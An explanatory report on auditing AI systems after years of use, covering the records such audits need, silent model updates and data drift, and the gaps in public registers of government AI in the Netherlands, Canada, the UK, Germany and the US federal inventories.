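# Auditing AI systems after years of use

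## What an audit of past use needs

A retrospective audit examines how an AI system behaved over a period of past use and what effects it had. The system might score benefit claims, rank job applicants, flag patients who are likely to deteriorate, or answer questions as a chatbot. Many organisations adopt such systems with little outside scrutiny, and the first close examination comes years later, after a complaint, a court case or a newspaper investigation. By then the people who chose the system may have left, the software has changed, and the auditor has to work with whatever documents, code and stored decisions survive.

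Writers on AI use the word "audit" loosely. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as an independent and systematic evaluation based on evidence, typically against standards set beforehand, and cites a definition under which the thing assessed may be "past or present behavior". The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which four British regulators work together, used the term more broadly in 2022. Its *Auditing algorithms* covers everything from checking a company's policies to inspecting its data and models, before launch as well as after. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers "assurance" for continuing evaluation aimed at improvement, arguing that "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive. An audit of past use is retrospective, whether or not it is punitive.

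Most audit methods test a system as it is on the day of the audit. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public-facing algorithms and quoted a definition by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini in which the auditor collects and analyses outcomes from a "fixed algorithm or defined model". The methods Bandy lists mostly fit that definition. Auditors query the system automatically (scraping), run programs that pose as users (sock puppets), or pay real users to try it (crowdsourcing). The result also holds for last year if the system has not changed since then, but after ten years of updates it probably does not hold for the first year.

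### Testing before release, monitoring, and looking back

Before release, developers forecast how a model will perform in use by testing it on benchmark questions or on past cases held back from training. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, grant that such tests catch some classes of failure, but point out that after release the incoming data shift, users adapt to the outputs, and people find uses that nobody planned for. The DRCF regulators add that an audit certificate describes a system at one point in time, while some developers retrain their models weekly or even daily, and the old performance figures may no longer hold after each retraining.

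*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement once a system is in at least partial operation. Its strictest form is continuous audit, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes as software assessing controls and risks all the time instead of at set intervals. Continuous audit gives the freshest results, but according to the same paper it is also the most technically demanding and least mature option.

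In practice, monitoring differs from a retrospective audit because the people who set it up decide in advance what to measure and then collect that data. A retrospective auditor chooses the question later, may ask something nobody thought of at the start, and can answer it only if someone happened to keep the right data.

### How the systems work and how they change

Daniel Lambauer, writing for the UK's National Audit Office, distinguishes traditional algorithms, which apply rules that people wrote, from machine-learning models, which derive their rules from data. Public auditors are used to checking written rules, but learned rules can be hard to understand or question. A public body that buys a model from outside may also not know how to maintain it.

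In an invented example, a regional benefits office has used a model since 2016 to pick out claims that may be fraudulent, and an auditor arrives in 2026. The office's supplier built the model from 50,000 claims that investigators had checked. For each claim, the supplier had the investigators' finding of fraud or no fraud and a list of features, such as household size, declared income and recent changes of address. A training program searched for the numbers, called weights, that best separated the two groups. In the simplest kind of model, each feature gets one weight, such as 12 points for a second change of address within a year or minus 5 for a long spell with the same employer. The weights and the surrounding code together determine what the model outputs. Large models have billions of weights, and a person cannot read any meaning from a single one.

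The supplier connected the model to the office's case software. Each new claim gets a score from 0 to 100, and a claim that scores 70 or more goes to an investigator, who can suspend payment during the check. "Updating" this system can mean several things. The supplier may retrain the model on newer claims, which changes the weights. A programmer may alter how the software calculates a recent change of address. A manager who is short of investigators may raise the threshold from 70 to 75, which changes who is investigated without changing the model.

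In 2024 the office adds a language model, which drafts a summary of the claimant's file for the investigator. Its developer trained it to predict the next fragment of text, using a very large body of text, and then trained it further on examples and on human ratings of its answers. An organisation that uses such a model adds its own components and settings. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe an imaginary bank whose engineers write prompt templates (standing instructions that go with each customer's question), set how long and how varied the answers may be, connect the model to a catalogue of current rates, add filters, and release the result to some customers first. Anyone who later wants to know why the assistant gave a certain answer needs to know the state of all these parts on that day. Even then, the model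 may not give the same answer again, since language models usually pick their words partly at random.

The office or its supplier has a copy of the fraud model, but neither has a copy of the language model. The language model is a served model, which runs on its developer's or a host's computers and which customers can reach only by sending requests. Each request contains an identifier, the name of the model that should answer. A snapshot identifier should name one fixed version, but the developer can point an alias to a new version at any time. OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026 lists "gpt-5.6" as an alias that routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol, and Google has "latest" aliases that move to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to keeping the weights fixed for each identifier, though the serving software can change and slightly alter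 the model's behaviour.

A silent update is a change that affects a system's behaviour but that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and date. Silent updates make developers' published test results less useful. Those results help a later auditor only if there is a chain of custody, meaning a checkable link from the published evaluation to the exact system that users received.

### Five records

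Verma and colleagues use "auditability" to mean the features of a system and the organisation around it that make an audit possible, including access to the system's data and decisions. For the benefits office, auditability requires five records. For example, the model scored one claim from March 2018 at 74, an investigator suspended payment for nine weeks, and the investigation found nothing wrong.

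The auditor first needs the model as it was in March 2018, not the copy running in 2026. That means the weights, the code that calculated the features, and the threshold. For the assistant that summarises files, the equivalent record would contain the identifier, the instructions and the settings. Hospital investigators would collect much the same under *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for reviewing failures of clinical AI. Its fields include the tool's verified version, release date, system prompt and any local configuration, along with both its approved use and its actual use.

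An audit needs the input values that the model received on the day it was used. The office's current database is a poor substitute because staff correct and overwrite it. For example, a claimant's address history in 2026 may include a move that nobody had entered in 2018.

An audit needs records that link each output to the action that followed. A score of 74 doesn't affect the claimant until somebody suspends the payment, and an investigator who suspends every flagged claim uses the model differently from one who reads the file first. Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a hospital assistant drafts visit notes. A safety team investigating missed follow-ups would need to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with hardly any edits.

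Later outcomes are the findings of the investigation, the result of any appeal, and the money the office recovered or had to pay back. They arrive months or years after the score, often in a different database. The remaining record is a dated history of changes. For this office, it would list each retraining, each change to the threshold, the redesign of the claim form, and the amendments to benefit law, with the name of the person who approved each change, if anyone did.

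A decision log stores much of this in one place, including each case's input, output, model version, time and resulting action. With such a log and an archive of old versions, the auditor can run the 2018 model again on the 2018 input and check whether it returns 74. If it returns 61, one of the records is wrong. Few auditors should expect to find such orderly records. In many language-model deployments, according to Ojewale and colleagues, the information is spread across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and email threads.

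### Four obstacles

Suppose the office has lost its project file from 2016. The auditor can still see from the data that claims at 70 and above went to investigators. But the board may have approved the model only for putting claims in order, not as grounds for suspending payment, or it may have set the threshold at 80. Without a record of the approval, the auditor can't tell whether the office used the model as authorised. Verma and colleagues trace such gaps to developers who work on several projects at once and tend to regard documentation as slow and optional, and to the lack of clear, enforced requirements for AI like those in healthcare.

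Drifted data also prevent an auditor from measuring how often the model flagged honest people in 2018. Suppose the auditor has the 2018 model but not the 2018 inputs, and so tests it on claims from 2026. The model wrongly flags 2 percent of honest employees and 10 percent of honest self-employed people. The self-employed made up 10 percent of honest claimants in 2018 and make up 30 percent in 2026. The test therefore shows that the model wrongly flags 4.4 percent of honest claimants overall, when the true figure for 2018 was 2.8 percent, even though the model's weights are the same.

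Data drift is a change over time in the cases that a system receives. Concept drift is a change in how the features of a case relate to the outcome. If a 2021 law lets claimants keep their earnings from a second job, a second employer stops being a sign of fraud, and the weight on that feature becomes wrong even though no one changed it. Statistical methods can help separate drift from a change in the model, but they need some data from the earlier period.

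Silent updates make redress harder. Suppose the supplier retrained the model at some point in 2019, told nobody, and kept only the new version, which wrongly treats a move into a women's refuge as a suspicious change of address. The auditor finds the fault and wants to know which claimants it affected, so that the office can compensate them. The auditor can rule out claims from 2017 and knows that the faulty version scored those from 2021, but nobody can tell which version scored a claim from the summer of 2019. The problem is worse with the language model, because its behaviour can change while its identifier stays the same, and the office has no weights to compare.

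Even if the office kept everything, the auditor would still lack a counterfactual. To judge whether the model reduced fraud, and whether a larger number of honest people lost payments than under the investigators' old methods, the auditor needs to know what would have happened to the same people if the office had not used the model, or if the model had decided otherwise. Every claim went through the model from 2016, so there is no untouched group for comparison. Figures from 2015 help only a little, because the caseload, the law and the staff changed as well. The outcome records are also skewed because the office learned the truth only about claims it investigated, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

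### What each kind of evidence can establish

The DRCF regulators sort audits into governance audits (policies and paperwork), empirical audits (inputs and outputs) and technical audits (code, data and method). They note that an empirical audit can detect a problem but does not generally reveal its cause. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommends reading the code to understand what an algorithm is for and what a machine-learning system optimises.

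Audits of past use need a finer division of evidence. Some evidence is public from the start, such as a register (called an inventory in US federal usage), which is a published list of the algorithms or AI systems that public bodies use. The auditor has to construct other evidence, for example through causal designs, which are comparisons arranged so that the auditor can attribute a difference in outcomes to the system. One such design compares claims that scored just below 70 with claims that scored just above it.

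| Evidence | What it can establish about the benefits office | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public registers | That the office reports using a fraud model, for what purpose and since when | How the model scored anyone; systems that the office left off the list |
| Documents and code | What the office and its supplier intended, which features they chose, who approved the model | What happened to claimants |
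| Surviving decision data | Who came under investigation, who lost payments, how groups of claimants differed | Why the scores differed; fraud in claims that nobody checked |
| Replay of an archived model | What one version returns for a given claim, and how the score moves when one feature changes | What investigators did with the score; whether that version was live on a given date |
| Causal designs | Whether a flag, or the arrival of the model, changed what happened to comparable claimants | Effects on claimants unlike those in the comparison |
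| Repeated tests of a served model | Whether the assistant's answers changed between two test dates | Behaviour before the first test; usually the cause of a change |

An auditor's access determines how much of this they can use. In Vadlamani and colleagues' scheme, a company's own teams typically see the inside of the model and its training (white-box access), trusted third parties see part of it (grey-box), regulators fall somewhere between the two, and outside researchers and users can only send inputs and read outputs (black-box). A journalist investigating the benefits office would probably start with a register and a request for documents, while a public audit office might be able to demand the code and the case data. Even with legal powers, a regulator can obtain the benefits office's inputs from 2018 only if somebody kept them.

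## How complete public registers of government AI are

A journalist investigating the benefits office can look in a public register without asking permission. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) traces the first registers to Amsterdam and Helsinki in September 2020 and cites a count of 69 active repositories worldwide by 2024. National governments have been slower. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government, but only three reported a mandatory list of uses and ten more reported an optional one.

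### What an entry contains and who checks it

Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. The register has fields for each system's identification number, name, description, main users, status, date, capabilities, data sources and results. It also has fields for the responsible department, the developer, any vendor, and the government's banks of personal information that the system draws on. The border agency's entry for SSAName3, software that flags high-risk travellers and goods, lists 28 such banks, more than any other entry. Almost a quarter of entries do not specify the data at all, and some have only a vague phrase such as "internal documents".

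The Dutch publication standard divides an entry into general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. Peljto and colleagues note that it has no field for training data. Officials can describe data in a general free-text field, but the form doesn't distinguish the data a model learned from from the data it now receives. If the invented benefits office filled in every Dutch field correctly, an auditor might still not learn that the supplier trained the fraud model on 50,000 checked claims, or which years those claims came from. A separate standard involving nine European cities has a required field for training data and covers how people can object, but cities choose whether to use it.

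Officials at the organisation that uses a system normally write its register entry themselves, and nobody independent has to verify it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at one Dutch municipality, where the official in charge of a piece of software passes information to the algorithm governance staff, who publish and maintain the entry. One such entry is for Avola, a tool that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and that caseworkers consult when they decide on claims. The entry is fairly full. It covers the datasets, the caseworker's discretion, the relevant articles of law and the complaints procedure, and mentions two impact assessments.

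The researchers then held interviews and mapping workshops with eight people from the municipality, civil society groups and municipal ombudsmen's offices. The participants identified hazards that nobody could have seen from the register alone, including denial of benefits, declining system performance and people's inability to contest wrong decisions. Eight people discussing one tool can't show how often register entries miss such hazards, but the entry they started from was not careless.

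### Missing fields and empty fields

A register entry may lack information about appeals because the form has no field for it, which Das and Guha call structural omission, or because an official left the field empty, which they call reporting omission. An auditor can follow up on an empty field, because someone at the agency saw the question and didn't answer it. If the form has no such field, the auditor can't infer anything about the agency from the gap, since even an office with an excellent appeals procedure had no obvious place to mention it.

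To measure both kinds of omission, Das and Guha collected 8,368 records from national and transnational lists covering 72 countries. They matched the original columns to 23 shared fields, so "human review required" and "human intervention", for example, counted as the same field. One system can appear on several lists, so there may be fewer systems than records. Das and Guha report 17 lists, but their other figures fit 16. They compared 120 pairs of lists, which is the number 16 lists would make, while 17 would make 136. They also had 14 national and two transnational sources left after excluding three countries' lists for lack of usable data.

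| Field | How many lists include it |
|---|---|
| System name, responsible organisation | All |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description, stage of use | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, US) |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| External evaluation | 2 (France, US) |
| Appeals | 1 (US) |

Registers rarely include some of the fields a later auditor would most want. An external evaluation from 2019, for instance, might contain test results for a version of the model that no longer exists. The counts depend on how Das and Guha matched the columns, and they exclude registers that cover a single city, such as the one that includes Avola. Officials may also mention a risk under "description" when the form has no better place for it, but an auditor can't search or compare entries by risk if the information appears only where an official happened to add it.

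Das and Guha then checked how often officials completed the fields that did exist. Counting each list's fields separately, there were 187. Every record had an answer in 115 of them, and fewer than half the records did in 24. The US inventory has 21 of the 23 fields, the most of any list, but its average completion rate is only 54.9 percent, and its appeals field is among the poorly completed ones. Argentina's completion rate is 100 percent, but its list has only five fields, so the average US record, with 11 or 12 completed fields, still has more than twice as many.

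### How many systems are missing

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central-government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used. They reported 433, of which only 5 percent were in the national register. The 433 include 167 experiments and 141 systems that had already been discontinued. Even if all the registered systems were among the remaining 125 or so, the register covered fewer than one in five of those. The organisations counted their own systems, so they may have missed some.

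The register has grown a lot since then. The Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) told parliament that the register held 675 algorithms on 1 January 2025 and 1,000 by 9 September. In the summer of 2026, Das and Guha counted 1,507 records. These totals can't be compared directly with the 433, because the register also includes algorithms used by municipalities and algorithms that are not AI. The growth does not show what share of central government's AI is now in the register.

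Some government AI systems stay out of public registers for years. *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (Dagblad010, 5 December 2026), citing the newspaper de Volkskrant, reported that the Dutch benefits agency had still not registered an algorithm it had used since 2022. The software looks for parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that the agency can offer them a personal adviser before they fall into debt. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, and the agency had found the great majority of them through the algorithm. The algorithm remained unregistered even after the Court of Audit criticised it in a public report in May 2025.

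The United Kingdom made its recording standard mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Its register had 33 records in January 2025, 125 in early 2026 and 133 by Das and Guha's count that summer. Officials had filled in nearly every field in these records, but some systems may have no record at all. Public Sector Tech Watch, a transnational list, has 135 British records, and Das and Guha could match only six of them to the official register. They warn that different names, definitions and updating times may have hidden some matches, and neither list is a complete count. Still, the overlap is much larger in Norway, where 48 of the 65 Norwegian records in Tech Watch also appear in the country's own inventory.

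Canada's register lists 409 AI systems from 42 of the federal government's more than 200 departments and agencies. Some of the others may have no AI to report, but an outsider can't tell which.

Germany has no federal register. Its closest equivalent is the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), where public bodies enter systems voluntarily. Peljto and colleagues report that it listed 46 systems in use at its launch in January 2025 and 115 in May 2026, along with 205 that were being planned or decommissioned. A footnote in their paper gives the operational share as two-thirds, but by these counts it is just over one-third. They found no entries from the Federal Criminal Police or the Federal Police, despite credible reports of AI use in German law enforcement.

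Police systems are likely to remain hard to find. The EU's AI Act requires a public database of high-risk systems, but systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public can't see. The definition of AI causes another gap. Non-binding guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025 treat linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, as examples of systems that are not AI. The fraud model at the invented benefits office adds up points for each feature, much as a regression does. If a register followed the guidelines, the office could leave the model out without breaking any rule, even though a high score can lead to a suspended payment.

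Systems that ended before anyone registered them are a particular problem for an audit of past use. In 2025 the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment reported that the Inlichtingenbureau, an agency, had 16 algorithms to register, down from 25 a year earlier, partly because it had stopped providing one service. People who lost money because of a discontinued system may have as much reason to complain as those dealing with a current one. Yet retired systems make up just 6.5 percent of the records for which Das and Guha could establish a stage of use, while about a third of the systems that Dutch organisations reported to the Court of Audit had ended. The two figures cover different countries and kinds of system, but the gap is large enough to suggest that registers omit many old systems.

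### A register for citizens

In its letter of September 2025, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties said the Dutch register is mainly meant to provide transparency to citizens, with a growing role for public bodies, supervisors and researchers. Officials did not build it for auditors. The aim is reasonable, since a person who wants to know whether software plays a part in their welfare claim, and where to complain about it, has little use for training data or old model versions.

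Parliament had asked the ministry to consider a legal duty to register. The ministry judged this too early because entries were increasing without one, departments had promised to register the high-risk AI they used by the end of 2025, and separate policy work on algorithmic decisions was likely to affect the register. The ministry also argued that complete and correct registration depends on solid supervision, so it wanted to turn its guidance on algorithms into standards that independent auditors could use to check organisations.

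The growth in entries partly supports this position. The Dutch register more than doubled in 18 months without a statute, and it is over ten times as large as the British one, although the British mandate covers only central departments. Officials who register a system may also manage it better. Peljto and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that registration made Dutch civil servants think about whether a system was justified, its legal basis and how they managed its risks. If they write any of this down, it helps a later auditor even when the public entry has little detail.

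Deadlines have kept moving, however. According to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 10 July, central government should have its risk-selection algorithms in the register by the end of 2026. These algorithms pick out people or cases for a closer check, as the invented benefits office's fraud model does. The letter allows organisations to withhold details, for example when fraudsters could exploit the selection criteria.

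The interior ministry also asked the Auditdienst Rijk, the central government's audit service, to test the quality and completeness of the entries. The results came out on 23 October 2026. According to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), the auditors examined 37 entries from ten central-government organisations. Officials had almost always filled in the administrative fields properly, but most of the substantive fields did not follow the publication standard. Officials had written almost exclusively about advantages under "considerations". The impact-assessment field was empty in two-thirds of the entries, and an outsider could not follow a third of the entries.

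Thirty-seven entries are a small part of the register, and central government may not be typical of the municipalities. But the last result matters even apart from auditing, because citizens have to be able to understand a register meant for them. The check also shows what completion rates leave out. Most Dutch records in Das and Guha's data had no match in Tech Watch. These were on average 84 percent complete, but that figure measures only whether a field contains something, while the Auditdienst Rijk read what officials had written.

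Five of the ten organisations also had no process for registering algorithms they had purchased, and two called this a blind spot. Officials were sometimes unsure whether the developer or the user of an algorithm should register it. An office that bought its fraud model from a supplier, as the invented office did, could therefore assume that the supplier would register the model, while the supplier assumed the office would.

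### What an auditor can take from an entry

A register entry is decent evidence that a system existed, at least as a project. It is weaker evidence that anyone used the system, because registers list plans and trials alongside working systems. In Canada, 44 percent of entries describe systems in development and 39 percent describe systems in production. An auditor therefore has to check each entry's status field. A missing entry proves very little in any of these countries, because many organisations have reported none or only some of the systems they use.

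The start of use is harder to establish. An entry's date shows only that the system existed by then. If the Dutch benefits agency registers its childcare algorithm in the last weeks of 2026, the system will already be about four years old. Some forms, like the Canadian one, have a separate date field, but a single date can't show when a supplier retrained a model or when officials changed how they used it.

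An auditor reviewing a system after years of use needs earlier versions of its register entry. Peljto and colleagues looked for such versions on the German marketplace and on Plattform Lernende Systeme, a broader German catalogue of AI projects in research and industry. They couldn't establish whether either platform keeps a history of changes. Neither publishes deadlines for new entries, requirements to update old ones or the steps of any review. The marketplace has fields for data-protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system the researchers analysed.

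Anja Lorenz's proposal for a German national register, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in 2025, includes bitemporal history, which means that the database stores two dates for each fact, when it became true and when someone recorded it. Suppose the invented benefits office began suspending payments automatically in March 2021, but officials didn't correct the entry until June 2023. With both dates, an auditor in 2026 can see when the practice changed and that the public entry was wrong for more than two years. If officials overwrote the old text, the auditor sees only the current practice and may assume that it goes back to 2016.

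Registers are most useful for finding out whom to ask. Every list in Das and Guha's comparison has a field for the responsible organisation, and it is filled in for 98 percent of the records. That organisation may not hold the technical files, though. In Canada, outside vendors developed 38 percent of the registered systems, according to Das and colleagues. Vendors can also be taken over, as happened to the contractor that developed Avola, according to De Troya and colleagues. An auditor who wants Avola's original design documents may therefore have to ask a company that had no part in the work.

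Even the organisation named in a register entry may have little evidence to hand over. Gemeente.nu reports that, in a companion study, the Auditdienst Rijk asked eight Dutch central-government organisations, including the tax authority, for evidence of how they managed their algorithms. Only three could largely substantiate that their algorithm complied with data-protection law, and only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose.

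## Following one system through the US federal inventories

An auditor is more likely to find earlier versions of a register entry in the United States than in most countries. An executive order from 2020 and a law from 2022 require federal agencies to list their AI uses every year, though the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the reporting rules, combines the lists into one public file. Each entry describes a "use case", meaning one purpose for which an agency uses or plans to use AI. Consolidated files exist for 2023, 2024 and 2025, so an outsider can try to read successive descriptions of the same system.

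Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), used Hurricane Score to rate noncitizens living in the community while their immigration cases were pending. Scores ran from one to five, and a higher score meant that a person seemed more likely to abscond. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), ICE began using the score in February 2019 and had retired it by July 2026. Even the 2023 file came about four years after ICE started scoring people.

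### Matching entries without identifiers

Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, tried to link the entries for every system across the three files. (A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has scraped and written over, leaving traces of the older text.)

| Release | Entries | Fields | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 | Agency, number and year |
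| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 | No column |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 | A different format; 704 entries have none |

A stable identifier would show immediately that two entries describe the same system, but none of the links Das and colleagues made came from an identifier. This is partly because of the rules in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which has a field for an identifier and forbids agencies to reuse a retired system's identifier, but lets them remove the column from the lists they publish.

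The researchers therefore worked from names and descriptions, comparing entries only within the same agency. Their software put titles into lower case, stripped punctuation and dropped words such as "AI". It accepted a pair automatically if the titles were identical. Where several entries shared a title, it told them apart by bureau, the part of the agency responsible. The Justice Department, for example, had two entries called "Thomson Reuters CLEAR", from different bureaus. The software also accepted a pair if one title began with the whole of the other and the shorter title had at least 40 characters. In every automatic match, neither entry could match any other.

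For the remaining entries, the software calculated a similarity score for each possible pair:

S = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. The title part is 0.45R + 0.35J + 0.20C. R measures how closely the two titles match in their characters and the order of those characters. J is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both titles, and C is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the shorter title.

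A 2024 entry was titled "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)", and a 2025 entry was titled "Taxpayer 90". The shorter title has far fewer than 40 characters, so the automatic rule didn't apply. The titles share two of four words, so J is 0.5. Both words of the shorter title appear in the longer one, so C is 1. R is about 0.54. Together, these values give a title score of 0.62. The descriptions added nothing, but similar bureau names brought the total to 0.51.

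An entry can resemble several others, so the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that pairs entries from two lists to maximize the total score without using any entry twice. The first author reviewed a proposed pair if S was at least 0.48 and the title score was at least 0.50. A title score of 0.35 was enough if the description score reached 0.45. The first author accepted the Taxpayer 90 pair but rejected the pairing of "Climate Change Assessment Tool" with "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which had scored 0.48. Someone had to read the proposed pairs because right and wrong matches had such similar scores. There is no list of correct matches to check these decisions against.

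This produced 254 links between 2023 and 2024 and 1,332 between 2024 and 2025. The software made 1,162 of the later links automatically, and the first author accepted 170 of the 186 other pairs it proposed. Joining the two sets gave 150 uses that the researchers could follow through all three years, about a fifth of the 2023 entries. As a check, they also matched 2023 directly to 2025, which gave 227 links. The direct link led to the same entry for 143 of the 150 uses and to a different entry for one, and the other six had no direct link. The 150 matches are therefore probably mostly right, although both sets came from the same scoring method and could share the same errors.

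About 800 entries from 2024 have no link to a 2025 entry, and these are harder to interpret. An agency may have stopped using the system, but it may also have renamed it, split it in two or moved it to another bureau. FedScoop noted that the FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition software, appeared in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 list. The absence alone doesn't show that the FBI stopped using it. Under the 2025 rules, an agency must list a retired use in one more inventory and can then leave it out, so anyone who starts from the newest file will miss most older systems.

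### Different questions each year

A link between two entries is only useful if they contain comparable information. Das and colleagues describe three mechanisms that make comparison harder, which they call redrawing, gating and overwriting. Redrawing happens when OMB changes the inventory's questions. Gating means that an agency's classification of a system determines which questions the agency has to answer about it. Overwriting happens when an agency replaces an old answer with a new one.

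Only eight items appear in all three releases. In 2024 OMB asked for the separate dates on which an agency started a project, put it into use and retired it, and for any contract numbers. The 2025 form has fields for one date, when operation or a pilot began, and for the vendor's name instead of the contract number. The contract number is more useful to an auditor because it leads to a particular set of documents.

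OMB also dropped a question about whether documentation, such as performance figures and intended use, was available for review. In 2024, agencies had reported complete documentation for only 17.2 percent of entries. OMB also removed a question about whether the AI could act without direct human involvement.

Some changes improved the record. The share of entries that name a technique rose from 44.4 percent in 2023 to 99.3 percent in 2025, though OMB didn't ask for the technique in 2024. The 2025 answers could be less specific, because officials picked from a list with options like "computer vision", whereas in 2023 they used their own words and might mention a convolutional neural network. OMB also moved common commercial products into a separate file, where each agency answers once for the whole organisation. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, without saying what data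 any particular office gave it or who checked the output.

### The high-impact class

In 2024 agencies had to label each use as rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. OMB's April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, introduced a single class called high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators, and provide fail-safes and a way to appeal.

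Agencies have to answer the inventory's questions about these safeguards only for deployed systems in this class. If an agency labels a use "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", it has to give a written reason but does not have to answer the safeguard questions.

Suppose the invented benefits office were a federal agency. Officials could call the fraud score a principal basis for suspending a payment, because without it the claim would probably never have reached an investigator. They could equally say that the investigator decides, in which case the public inventory need not mention appeals. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, made a similar objection in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, arguing that high-impact AI usually informs a human, so it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part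 of the decision process.

Das and colleagues linked 272 uses that agencies had labelled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 to their entries in the 2025 inventories. Agencies labelled 228 of them high-impact in 2025. Of the other 44, they put 16 in the "presumed" category and 28 directly in "not high-impact". Agencies don't have to explain a direct move to "not high-impact", and they gave no explanation for 18 of the 28. The reasons they wrote for the "presumed" category were often not specific. The Justice Department used the same sentence, taken from the definition, for all 32 of its entries in that category.

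The Justice Department's use of LexisNexis Accurint shows the effect. The department described the outputs identically in 2024 and 2025 but moved the use out of the top class. It had left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024, when it was supposed to answer, and it no longer had to answer in 2025.

Some of the 44 moves may have been correct, if agencies were too cautious in 2024 or the test has since become narrower. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) treats "principal basis" as a new standard that replaced "control or significantly influence", but Das and colleagues describe the 2024 definition as already using "principal basis". The 2025 inventory twice lists PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. It is high-impact in one Justice Department office's entry and not high-impact in another's. A change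 of standard can't explain that difference. According to Brookings, PATTERN has helped determine who is eligible for early release.

Brookings made its own comparison of 2024 and 2025 and found fewer downgrades.

| | Das and colleagues | Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for matching | Title, description and bureau, with manual review | Agency and name |
| Uses matched, 2024 to 2025 | 1,332 | More than 1,000 |
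| Stayed in the top class | 228 | 175 |
| Left the top class | 44 | 32 |
| Share that left | 16.2% | 15.5% |

Matching by name misses systems that agencies renamed, which explains at least part of the gap. The shares are almost the same, so the renamed systems don't seem to have left the top class much more often than the others. Brookings also found eight uses that became high-impact for the first time, and Das and colleagues found 13 that had previously been neither rights- nor safety-impacting.

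Neither comparison covers systems without a match. Brookings counted 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses in the whole 2024 inventory, so about 79 have no linked entry in 2025. These unmatched uses outnumber the known downgrades, and they were among the systems that most needed following.

Brookings also found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Das and colleagues give lower figures for blank answers, such as 44.9 percent of these uses for the question about potential impacts. The studies measured missing information differently. Brookings counted a use as lacking information if any required item was missing, and it treated answers such as "in process" as missing when the system was already running. Das and colleagues assessed each question separately and counted almost any text as an answer. The Justice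 Department reported operator training as in progress for all its high-impact entries, which Das and colleagues' method counts as an answer and Brookings' method counts as missing information. Agencies reported that training was established for only 18.1 percent of deployed high-impact uses.

### Replaced answers

Hurricane Score stayed in the inventory from 2024 to 2025, but DHS changed what it disclosed about it.

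| | 2024 entry | 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of error | False positives and bias | False positives |
| Demographic features | Country of origin included | Country of origin no longer listed |
| Contesting an outcome | Established process | Appeal precluded by law |

DHS also added in 2025 that the score was one of many factors in managing a case. DHS didn't explain any of these changes. ICE may have removed country of origin from the model, which would matter a great deal to people the model had scored earlier. Or the model may have stayed the same while somebody filled in the form differently. OMB had also reworded the question about appeals, so the new answer may not mean that anyone lost a right. The comparison gives an auditor precise questions to ask ICE about a period of about a year, but it isn't evidence that the model changed.

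Most of the gains and losses in other entries came from two agencies. Das and colleagues examined four questions that agencies had to answer for the same uses in both years, including what data a system used and whether it involved personal information. The Justice Department supplied 89 percent of the new answers in 2025, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 84 percent of those that disappeared. In 2024 the Justice Department left the question about personal information blank for every use that required an answer, and in 2025 it answered for all of them. The VA answered for nearly all its uses in 2024 and for none of the 159 that required an answer in 2025.

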